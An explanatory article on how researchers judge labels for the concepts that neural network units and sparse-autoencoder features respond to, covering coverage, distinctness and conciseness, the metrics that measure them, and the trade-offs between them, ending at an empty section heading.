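# Conciseness, coverage and distinctness in explanations of the concepts a neural network has learned

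## What does it mean to explain a concept that a neural network has learned?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Training adjusts the weights that govern these calculations until the outputs are right. The trained network may recognise hundreds of kinds of scene, but its internal numbers have no labels, so anyone who wants to know what they stand for has to work it out afterwards.

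Much of the work of explaining a network's concepts is attaching descriptions to parts of the network. For example, a researcher might notice that one number in a late layer is high for pictures of tennis courts, baseball stadiums and bullrings, and describe it as "sports fields". That description is an explanation of a concept. Ideally, it is short (conciseness) and applies to everything the concept includes (coverage) but to nothing that belongs to an opposing concept (distinctness). Improving one of these properties often worsens another.

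### Units, activations and members

The parts of a network that researchers describe are called units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that gives a single number, called its activation, for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of activations. A direction is a weighted sum of several entries in the same layer. Researchers can find a direction for the concept "stripes" by recording the layer's activations for pictures with and without stripes and fitting a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's weights define the direction.

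Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron is not always the natural thing to describe. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons from a scene-recognition network by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, neurons also become polysemantic when the directions that represent features are perfectly separate but don't line up with individual neurons.

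Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around the problem. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the layer's list of numbers, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the activation of one SAE feature, zero for most inputs. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The approximations explained at least 65% of the variance in the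 layer, which leaves room for a good deal that no feature in the dictionary accounts for. The method has since become routine: Google's Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes, supplies SAEs for every size of the Gemma 3 language models.

Activations vary by degree, but whether an input belongs to a concept is a yes-or-no question. Researchers therefore choose a threshold, call the unit active when its activation exceeds that threshold, and treat the inputs that activate the unit as the concept's members. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sets each unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed it. The members are regions of images, because each unit in this kind of network has a separate activation for each location. For a language network, Mu and Andreas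 counted any activation above zero as active.

The choice of activation threshold affects how well a label fits. The strongest activations of one SAE feature that Templeton and colleagues examined are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore an excellent label at a high threshold, but at a low one it leaves out many of the inputs that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weak activations, including that the feature responds faintly to related ideas and that the SAE separates features imperfectly. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, lowered the threshold for 100 randomly chosen units and found that some categories of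 label became more common and others rarer. They conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation, which would mean that there is no single answer to what a unit responds to unless the level is specified.

### The inputs and the wording

Logicians call the set of things a concept applies to its extension, which is separate from the words used to describe that set. Mu and Andreas build their method on this distinction. For them, a good explanation of a unit picks out the same inputs as the unit does. An explanation can do this fairly well and still read like nonsense. Their method described one unit as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures have vertical rails in common, but the dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the method approximated the concept by combining labels it did have.

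An explanation's vocabulary is the set of words, labelled concepts or examples it can draw on. Zhou and colleagues used 1,197 labels, and they warn that a unit will look uninterpretable if it matches a sensible concept that is not among them.

Explanations come in four main forms:

- **A word.** The method of Zhou and colleagues gives the sports-field unit the label "bullring".
- **A phrase or sentence.** "References to the 1980s" is an example from Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Usually a second language model writes the description after seeing texts that strongly activate the unit.
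- **A logical formula.** "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is one that Mu and Andreas found, for a unit that responds to water of other colours.
- **A set of typical examples.** Four cropped pictures of wheels, with no text, leave the viewer to see what they share.

Examples can convey a concept that has no name, but they leave readers to guess what else it covers. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) showed 30 people groups of image fragments and asked them to describe each group in one word. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A picture of someone's hand would belong to the concept under the first reading but not the second.

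### Coverage, distinctness and conciseness

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a toy example. There are six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only on the pets. The label "dog" misses the cat. The label "animal" covers all three pets but also the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Pet" and "dog or cat" both match the unit's activity exactly, but "pet" is shorter.

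Coverage is the share of the concept's members to which the explanation applies, and the label "dog" leaves some of them out. Someone who trusts the label will not expect the unit to respond to the members it omits. Labels for polysemantic units are especially prone to this problem. If a unit responds to both cats and car bonnets, a label that mentions only cats may look entirely convincing to someone who has seen only the cat examples.

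Distinctness is the share of the inputs satisfying the explanation that are members, and "animal" scores poorly on it. Someone who reads an overly broad label will think the unit responds to inputs that it does not respond to. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for SAE features, which described one feature as concerning web development instructions. Texts generated to match that description did not activate the feature, but texts generated from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated it strongly.

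Feldhus and Kopf use the word "purity" for much the same property as distinctness, and "coverage" as here.

Conciseness is how short an explanation is, which researchers measure by counting its words, formula terms, concepts or examples. A dictionary of 34 million features needs short explanations because nobody can read a paragraph about each feature. Conciseness also matters for a single unit, because a complete list of the inputs that activate it would have perfect coverage and perfect distinctness but would leave the reader to find the pattern.

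### Distinct from what?

An explanation is distinct only relative to an opposing concept, a concept it must distinguish the explained concept from. Somebody has to choose the opposing concept, and the explanation needed depends on that choice, even though the explained concept stays the same. For example, "four-legged animal" separates dogs from cars but not from cats, so to separate dogs from cats, the explanation has to mention something like barking or the shape of the muzzle.

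The choice of comparison examples can shape an explanation before anyone writes a label. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) discusses directions for relative concepts, such as brown hair against black hair. A direction that separates brown-haired people from black-haired people should mainly carry information about colour. If the comparison is with random photographs instead, the direction can also draw on the presence of hair or of a person. A different random set may also move the boundary between positive and negative examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one group of researchers who avoided this problem by averaging the activations of the positive examples alone.

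Researchers often explain a single unit without naming an opposing concept. The inputs in their test data that leave the unit inactive then serve as the opposition. If three cars replaced the bear, the monkey and the flamingo in the toy case, "animal" would explain the pet unit perfectly. A claim that a label is distinct therefore means little unless researchers also report what else was in the test set.

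### Two tasks that share a name

"Concept explanation" also refers to the different task of listing the concepts by which a network recognises a class. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) gives the example of whether the stripe pattern or the bushy background counts for more when a network classifies a picture as a tiger. This kind of explanation accounts for a decision by listing concepts, each of which may still need its own label.

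ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, performs this second task. It cuts pictures of one class into fragments at three resolutions, groups the fragments that produce similar activations, and discards those that fit their group poorly. It then rates each group by the fraction of the class's pictures for which moving the activations slightly in the group's direction raises the network's score for the class. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

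In this setting, conciseness instead means listing few concepts. A short list may omit something the decision depends on, so Yeh and colleagues measure how much of the network's accuracy can be recovered from the listed concepts alone. Their extreme example is a network whose output depends on whether an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are "yes". If the list omits even one input, the others predict the output no better than guessing.

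Ghorbani and colleagues also drew up an early list of requirements for concept-based explanations. Meaningfulness requires that an example of a concept make sense on its own, as a fragment showing a wheel does but a single pixel does not. Coherency requires that examples of a concept resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept be necessary for correctly predicting the class. They did not claim the list was complete, and it has obvious gaps for judging a label. Coherency comes close to distinctness, but it concerns the examples rather than the words that describe them. The list does not address an explanation's length or whether it covers all of a concept's members. ACE in fact discards unusual fragments to keep its groups coherent, which is sensible for finding clean concepts but would be a poor way to find everything a unit responds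 to.

### What a unit responds to and what it does

Importance captures the effect on the network's output, which coverage, distinctness and conciseness leave out. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this effect can be quite different from what activates a feature. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. Together the two observations suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Across several language models, descriptions based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions based on the feature's effect on output words were generally better at predicting what it does to the output.

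Establishing a feature's effect on the model's output requires a separate experiment. Templeton and colleagues first found a feature that was active on bugs in several programming languages and inactive on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. To learn about its effects, they forced the feature to a high value while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that even an accurate label drawn from activating texts cannot specify what suppressing the feature would change. Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature at all, even if words describe it well. Coverage and distinctness compare an explanation with the inputs that activate a unit, so a label can be perfect on both and still be no guide to what would happen if someone switched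 the unit off.

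## How are coverage, distinctness and conciseness measured?

To measure coverage and distinctness, a researcher needs two yes-or-no answers about every input in a test set: does it activate the unit, and does the explanation apply to it? An input with two yeses is a hit. An input that activates the unit although the explanation doesn't apply to it is a miss, and one that satisfies the explanation without activating the unit is a false alarm. Most inputs usually get two noes. The definitions are then

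coverage = P(explanation applies | unit active) = hits / (hits + misses)

distinctness = P(unit active | explanation applies) = hits / (hits + false alarms)

where P is a probability and the bar means "given that". False alarms don't enter into coverage and misses don't enter into distinctness, so researchers often join the two in a single score. The usual choices are intersection over union (IoU) and the F1-score:

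IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and distinctness, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. IoU gives lower values, but the two measures rank explanations in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

A combined score doesn't show which kind of error an explanation makes. An IoU of 0.5 can come from perfect coverage with distinctness of 0.5, from perfect distinctness with coverage of 0.5, or from two-thirds on both. Anyone deciding which criterion to sacrifice therefore needs the separate scores.

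The pets unit of Oikarinen and colleagues, which is active on two dogs and a cat out of six animals, shows the arithmetic.

| Label | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Coverage | Distinctness | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

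"Animal" has perfect coverage because it applies to every picture, as would the label "picture". "Dog" has perfect distinctness because both dogs activate the unit, and missing the cat does not affect distinctness. "Cat" also has perfect distinctness, based on only one picture. Coverage alone is therefore easy to satisfy with a very broad label, and distinctness alone with a very narrow one.

### Deciding whether an explanation applies

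Oikarinen and colleagues' NeuronEval framework covers 19 published evaluations, each of which starts from two lists with one entry per input. One list holds the unit's activations, and the other records how far the explanation applies to each input. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into one number. A computer can read the activations directly, but a judge has to decide whether an explanation such as "pet" applies to a picture. The framework separates this decision from the choice of metric.

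The second list can come from human raters, a dataset's existing labels, another model or the prompts used to generate the inputs. Evaluations also differ in which inputs they use and in whether each entry stands for a whole input or for a single pixel or token.

In perhaps the most common evaluation, human raters see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label describes them. This measures only coverage. It is popular because it takes little work, since raters only have to look at inputs that activate the unit. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, measuring distinctness means checking the label against the other 999 as well. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric sensitive to failures of both coverage and distinctness.

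### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics using two tests. Each test takes a unit and its best-fitting label, then makes the label worse in a known way. A usable metric should give the worse label a lower score.

In the Missing Labels Test, the researchers take the inputs to which a label applies and remove the label from each with probability one half, so that it behaves like a label that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they add the label to other inputs, chosen at random, until it applies to about twice as many as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. They then recompute the metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and count the units for which it falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of units in both tests.

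The tests used both real units, from image and language networks in eight settings, and simulated units that match their label perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Distinctness | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
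| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

Correlation measures whether activations are high where the label applies and low where it doesn't. Cosine similarity does much the same but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under a curve of distinctness against coverage, drawn by varying how strongly the label must apply to count. AUC is the chance that the label fits a random active input better than a random inactive one. Of the six metrics not in the table, four fail and two are borderline.

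Coverage and distinctness fail as the pets example suggests. Extra labels can only add hits, so coverage never falls. Deleting labels at random leaves the proportion of hits among the remaining labels roughly unchanged, so distinctness rises about as often as it falls.

Most of the other failures happen because the unit is rarely active. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the unit and the label agree, including those where the unit is inactive and the label is absent. Suppose a unit is active on one input in a thousand and its label matches it perfectly. If the label is removed from half of those inputs, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. AUC has the same weakness with labels that are too broad. In the simulations, doubling the size of a perfect label for a unit this rare lowered AUC by only 0.0008. IoU ignores inputs where the unit is inactive and the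 label is absent, so its fall does not depend on how rare the unit is. The effect of rarity matters especially for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

Sampling can distort a metric that otherwise works. To save labelling, some evaluations take half their inputs from the unit's strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues list Templeton and colleagues' scoring of SAE feature labels as one example. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, and its label applies to all of those inputs but also to 1% of the rest, false alarms outnumber hits ten to one and distinctness is about 0.09. In a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, the expected number of false alarms is only 0.25, so distinctness appears to be about 0.99. Correcting for the uneven sampling would remove the bias but make the estimate noisier.

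Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, because random deletions and additions may not closely resemble the mistakes in real labels. The results were nearly the same. Coverage still never fell when a broader category replaced the right one, and IoU fell for 99.8% of units.

### Testing a label on generated inputs

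Some evaluations generate new inputs from a label and check whether they activate the unit. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) prompts an image generator with the label and compares the unit's activations on the resulting pictures with those on a control set of photographs. It scores the comparison with a version of AUC and the difference in mean activation, neither of which passes the Missing Labels Test. Pictures generated from "dog" should activate the pets unit as reliably as pictures generated from "pet", so both labels would score well.

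The method separates right labels from wrong ones. For output units of one image classifier, whose classes are known, Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for true labels and 0.47 for random ones. But rejecting a random label is much easier than noticing that a plausible label covers only half of what it should. Generated inputs are a reasonable way to estimate distinctness, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest also estimating coverage from existing data and combining the two estimates into an F1 score.

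### Units whose concept is known

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the metrics on units whose correct labels they already knew. Most were in a network's final layer, where each unit stands for one class or one word. The researchers paired every unit with every candidate label, computed each metric for each pair, and checked how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair ranked above every incorrect pair, and guessing gives a result near 0.

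Correlation had the highest average score across ten settings (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and IoU and F1 (0.81 each). Distinctness alone scored 0.80, coverage alone 0.67 and rank correlation 0.09. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full activations, whereas IoU requires a threshold and no single threshold suits every unit.

Coverage is a poor measure when the candidate labels include broad categories, because a broad label covers a narrow unit just as well as the right label does. On a classifier with 1,000 image classes, coverage, distinctness and IoU all scored 0.999. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, both as units and as candidate labels, coverage fell to 0.08, while distinctness fell only to 0.86 and IoU to 0.88. On this evidence, distinctness is a much safer guide than coverage if a researcher can measure only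 one, although the Missing Labels Test shows that distinctness still cannot rule out a label that is too narrow.

Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant shift in activations, a flaw that its average result doesn't show. Adding 1 to every activation in one network reduced its result from 0.90 to 0.04 but left every other metric unchanged. Such a shift makes no real difference to a hidden unit, since the next layer can cancel it out, so correlation is the better choice. Hidden units may also differ from final-layer units in ways that would change the ranking of the metrics, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on that ranking too heavily.

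### The same name for different quantities

Most papers call these quantities "recall" and "precision", but they differ on which name refers to which quantity. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) reverses the names used in the NeuronEval paper, although the same three people wrote both.

| Quantity | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Name in Yan and colleagues |
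|---|---|---|
| P(explanation applies \| unit active), here coverage | recall | precision |
| P(unit active \| explanation applies), here distinctness | precision | recall |

The difference comes from what counts as the truth. If the unit's activity is the truth and the explanation is a prediction of it, recall is the share of active inputs that the explanation picks out. If the concept is the truth and the unit is a detector for it, recall is the share of the concept's instances that activate the unit. Both conventions are legitimate, but the label "dog" for the pets unit has a recall of 0.67 under the first and 1 under the second, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing figures from two papers. IoU, F1 and accuracy are the same under both conventions.

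"Coverage" has a second meaning too, in work on concept induction. This is a logical method that searches for an expression that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, used it to label units, with about two million classes from Wikipedia as the vocabulary. The positives were pictures that activated the unit and the negatives were pictures that didn't. They ranked expressions by a "coverage score":

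(positives that satisfy the expression + negatives that do not) / (all positives and negatives)

This measure is the same as accuracy, and it can be high when coverage in the ordinary sense is very low. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, an expression that applies to two of the positives and none of the negatives scores (2 + 980) / 1,000 = 0.982, even though it misses 18 of the 20 positives. An expression that applied to nothing would score 0.98.

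Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used the same formula. They counted a picture as positive if the unit's activation was at least 80% of its highest value and as negative if it was at most 20%, and left out the rest. All the labels they list scored between 0.961 and 1.000. They then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network, which gives an estimate of distinctness. "Paper towels, jar" scored 0.999, but none of its 87 pictures activated the unit. "Road" scored lower, at 0.984, but all 167 of its pictures activated the unit.

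The image search was a much better check, but labels that were too narrow could still pass. The researchers accepted a label if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit, regardless of how many other pictures did too. "Central reservation", the strip that divides two directions of traffic, passed with 96%. But 85% of the pictures they had retrieved for other labels activated the same unit. There were roughly 5,600 of those, so the "central reservation" pictures made up only about 3% of all the pictures that activated it. Some of the others will also have shown a central reservation, but many came from searches for things like saucepans and soap dispensers. The unit responded about twice as strongly to the "central reservation" pictures on average, so the label has some basis but is far too narrow.

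*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) still uses concept induction. It also selects expressions by how well they separate positives from negatives, but then tests the results on held-out images. Only 27.4% of 48,013 pairings of a unit with a visual feature passed this test.

### Rare concepts and small test sets

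Even with the right formula, a score can be unreliable if it rests on very few inputs. Yan and colleagues simulated a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, first with a label that also applies to 5% of inputs and then with one that applies to only 0.1%. The true values follow from these proportions. The last two columns show estimates of the rare label's scores from 10,000 inputs.

| Score | True value, common label | True value, rare label | Inputs the rare label's score rests on | Error limit |
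|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.02 | 500 | ±0.06 |
| Distinctness | 0.60 | 0.90 | 10 | ±0.43 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.02 | 501 | ±0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.95 | 10,000 | ±0.01 |

The error limit comes from Yan and colleagues' formula, √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of inputs in the denominator of the score's formula and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error, 5% in this table. The limit is a guarantee, and the typical error is smaller. The limit is widest for distinctness, because only ten of the 10,000 inputs satisfy the rare label. The limit for AUC is equally wide. Reducing the limit for distinctness to 0.06 would take about 500 inputs that satisfy the rare label, and so about half a million inputs in all.

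In the simulations, accuracy converged to its true value fastest for both labels. It may be this stable across test sets only because it hardly varies in general, since it barely changes between a label that covers 60% of the unit's members and one that covers 2%.

Searching a large vocabulary makes it more likely that some label will score well by luck. With 500 inputs, the limit on sampling error is 0.06 for a single label, but it must widen to 0.10 to hold for 1,000 candidate labels at once. The label with the highest measured score can then have a true score up to 0.20 below that of the best label.

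Small test sets change the labels as well as the scores. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect, which chooses labels using a model trained to match images with text, on sets of 100 to 50,000 images. It labelled one unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage" depending on the size of the set, and another "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles".

They also drew 100 random resamples of a single test set and relabelled the units on each one. For one image network, a unit's most frequent label was chosen in 67% of the resamples on average with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with Zhou and colleagues' method. For another network, the average for Zhou and colleagues' method was 28%. Differences of a few hundredths in coverage or IoU between two labels should therefore carry little weight unless they persist across resamples.

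### Counting length

None of the 18 metrics can penalise an explanation's length, because NeuronEval defines them to take only the two lists as input, not the wording. "Pet" and "dog or cat" therefore get identical scores on all of them.

Choosing the explanation with the highest score can favour longer labels. Suppose a unit is active on 99 of the 100 dogs in a test set and on nothing else. "Dog" has an IoU of 0.99, and "dog, except the wet one on the beach" has an IoU of 1. The longer label scores higher, even though the exception may be an accident of that test set. The researcher has to set a maximum length or subtract a penalty for each added word, which means judging how much extra accuracy justifies another word. Scores from two labelling methods are also hard to compare unless the explanations are about equally long.

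The simplest measure of conciseness is the number of words, but this doesn't account for how hard the words are or how much they convey. In the 2024 study by Dalal and colleagues, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "mississauga", a city in Ontario. Yan and colleagues report that it gave other units labels like "fostering" and "bibliographic". Each label is a single word, but a reader would struggle to say which pictures it describes. Similarly, a technical term is concise only for specialists, because other readers also need its definition.

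Researchers measure the conciseness of a logical formula by counting its terms. For example, concept induction described one unit as "footboard AND chain", which has two terms. This count treats AND, OR and NOT as equally easy to follow. It also depends on the vocabulary, because a unit that responds to pets can be described with one term if the vocabulary contains "pet" but needs two if it contains only "dog" and "cat".

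Vocabulary size also affects an explanation's length if length is measured in bits (yes-or-no choices). Picking one of Zhou and colleagues' 1,197 labels takes about 10 bits, while picking one of two million Wikipedia classes takes about 21, so one Wikipedia class is about as long as two of Zhou and colleagues' labels. Bits put different vocabularies on one scale, but they measure how much information it takes to specify a label, not how hard the label is to understand.

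When an explanation is a list, the natural measure is the number of concepts on it. In a 2023 study, Dalal and colleagues took the 50 best expressions for one unit and removed duplicates, which left 15 concepts, including "floor" and "flooring", "window" and "windowpane", and "picture" and "painting". Counting concepts treats these near-synonyms as separate ideas. Neither the count nor the list shows how the concepts combine, for example whether a picture needs all 15 to activate the unit or only one.

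When an explanation is made of examples, its conciseness is measured by the number of examples. A researcher can still measure coverage and distinctness by showing people a few pictures that activate a unit and asking whether a new picture belongs with them. But a cluttered street scene and a cropped picture of a wheel each count as one example, although the street scene leaves far more possibilities open for what activates the unit. The number of pictures also can't be compared directly with the number of words. To find out whether four pictures are more concise than a five-word phrase, a researcher would have to measure how long people spend on each and how well they can then predict what activates the unit.

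## Why can an explanation not always have all three?

The three criteria conflict when no short expression in the vocabulary applies to exactly the inputs that activate the unit. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100 test images: six dogs, three cats and a toy rabbit. The other 90 images include no dogs or cats, but they do include 21 animals, 12 of them live rabbits, and nine toys that are not rabbits. The vocabulary has five words ("dog", "cat", "rabbit", "animal" and "toy"), which an explanation may join with "and" or "or". The toy rabbit counts as a toy and as a rabbit, but not as an animal.

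The table compares five explanations. The word counts leave out "and" and "or".

| Explanation | Words | Misses | False alarms | Coverage | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| dog or cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| dog or cat or toy | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.53 |
| dog or cat or (toy and rabbit) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of the five explanations is best on all three criteria. The last one matches the unit exactly but is the longest. "Dog" is as short as possible but misses four of the ten members. "Animal" covers three of those four but produces 21 false alarms.

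An explanation is on the trade-off frontier if no alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All five explanations are on it. "Cat" is not, because "dog" is equally short and distinct and covers more. "Dog or cat or rabbit" is not on it either. It covers all ten members in three words, as "dog or cat or toy" does, but it wrongly applies to 12 live rabbits, while "dog or cat or toy" wrongly applies to nine toys. Nobody has a reason to choose an explanation off the frontier. Choosing between two on it means deciding how much one criterion matters compared with another.

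### A price for every error and every word

One way to decide is to put a price on each kind of failure and look for the lowest total. The statisticians Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, did this for explanations made of examples. Their main illustration is a set of 7,291 small images of handwritten digits. They wanted a short list of images, called prototypes, that would show someone what each digit looks like in the data. A prototype covers every training image within a chosen distance of it. A good set of prototypes for a digit then

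- covers as many training images of that digit as possible,
- covers as few images of other digits as possible, and
- contains as few prototypes as possible.

The three properties are coverage, distinctness and conciseness. For each digit, the other nine digits are the opposing concepts. The method picks some 7s with a serif and some without, but avoids 7s that look like 1s. It also picks many more 0s than 1s, because people write 0 in more ways.

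To turn the three criteria into one problem, Bien and Tibshirani minimise

Σ ξᵢ + Σ ηᵢ + λ Σ αⱼₗ

where αⱼₗ is 1 if image j is a prototype for digit l and 0 if it is not. For every training image i, the solution must satisfy two conditions:

number of prototypes of its own digit that cover image i ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

number of prototypes of other digits that cover image i ≤ ηᵢ

The first condition forces ξᵢ to be 1 if no prototype of the right digit covers the image, so the first sum counts the uncovered images. The second condition forces ηᵢ to equal the number of prototypes that cover the image wrongly, so the second sum counts wrong coverings. The third sum counts the prototypes, and λ is the penalty for each one. This is an integer program, meaning an optimisation problem in which some unknowns (here the α's) must be whole numbers.

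Bien and Tibshirani point out that avoiding images of other digits may require leaving some images of the right digit uncovered. In an earlier version, *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), they describe the total as a compromise between classifying the training images correctly and using few prototypes, where λ sets the balance between them. Increasing the distance within which a prototype covers images lets it cover more images of its own digit, but also more images of other digits.

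The same cost applies to the ten-image example if words take the place of prototypes:

cost = misses + false alarms + λ × words

| Explanation | Cost | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 + λ | 4.25 | 5 | **8** |
| animal | 22 + λ | 22.25 | 23 | 26 |
| dog or cat | 1 + 2λ | 1.5 | **3** | 9 |
| dog or cat or toy | 9 + 3λ | 9.75 | 12 | 21 |
| dog or cat or (toy and rabbit) | 4λ | **1** | 4 | 16 |
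| no explanation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When λ is below 0.5, the full formula scores best. Leaving out the toy rabbit saves two words and adds one miss, which is an improvement once two words count for more than one error, so "dog or cat" scores best from 0.5 to 3. Leaving out the cats as well saves one more word and adds three more misses, so "dog" scores best from 3 to 6. Above 6, one word counts for more than missing all six dogs, so giving no explanation scores best.

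Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of training images, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties between equally accurate solutions. With 100 images, λ would be 0.01 and the full formula would have the lowest total penalty, because one error would count as much as 100 words. Their default therefore sacrifices conciseness when the criteria conflict, which is reasonable for summarising a dataset but would be odd for labelling millions of features.

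### What a single score leaves out

"Animal" is on the frontier, but no value of λ selects it. It is as long as "dog", so both get the same length penalty, but it makes 22 errors and "dog" makes four. This result depends on counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as only 0.1, the total penalty for "animal" falls to 3.1 + λ, which is the lowest of the five for any λ between 2.1 and 6.9. Someone who plans to check by hand every input that fits the label might well accept that weighting, since a false alarm wastes a glance and a miss goes unnoticed. "Dog or cat or toy" is harder to justify, because it has the lowest penalty only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and then only for a narrow range of λ. IoU and F1 also have a built-in weighting of the two kinds of error, though it is less visible.

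Adding up costs can also pass over a good explanation at every possible price. Suppose the ten members are instead five dogs, one cat and four toy rabbits. The candidates now cost:

- "dog": 5 + λ
- "dog or cat": 4 + 2λ
- "dog or (toy and rabbit)": 1 + 3λ
- the full formula: 4λ

"Dog or cat" makes fewer errors than any other two-word explanation, but no λ selects it. It has a lower weighted sum than "dog" only if λ is below 1, and a lower one than "dog or (toy and rabbit)" only if λ is above 3. This is because allowing a second word removes just one error, while allowing a third removes three more. As λ decreases, the selected explanation therefore goes directly from one word to three, even if the reader has room for exactly two.

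A researcher can avoid this problem by setting a maximum length and a minimum coverage, then looking for the most distinct explanation that meets both. In the original example, a limit of one word and a minimum coverage of 0.9 selects "animal", while a limit of three words and full coverage selects "dog or cat or toy". Every explanation on the frontier is the best choice under some pair of limits. But limits are rigid. A minimum coverage of 0.91 excludes "dog or cat" however good it is otherwise, whereas a penalty for missed coverage would let its conciseness and distinctness compensate for one missed toy rabbit.

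### Why the shortest explanation is hard to find

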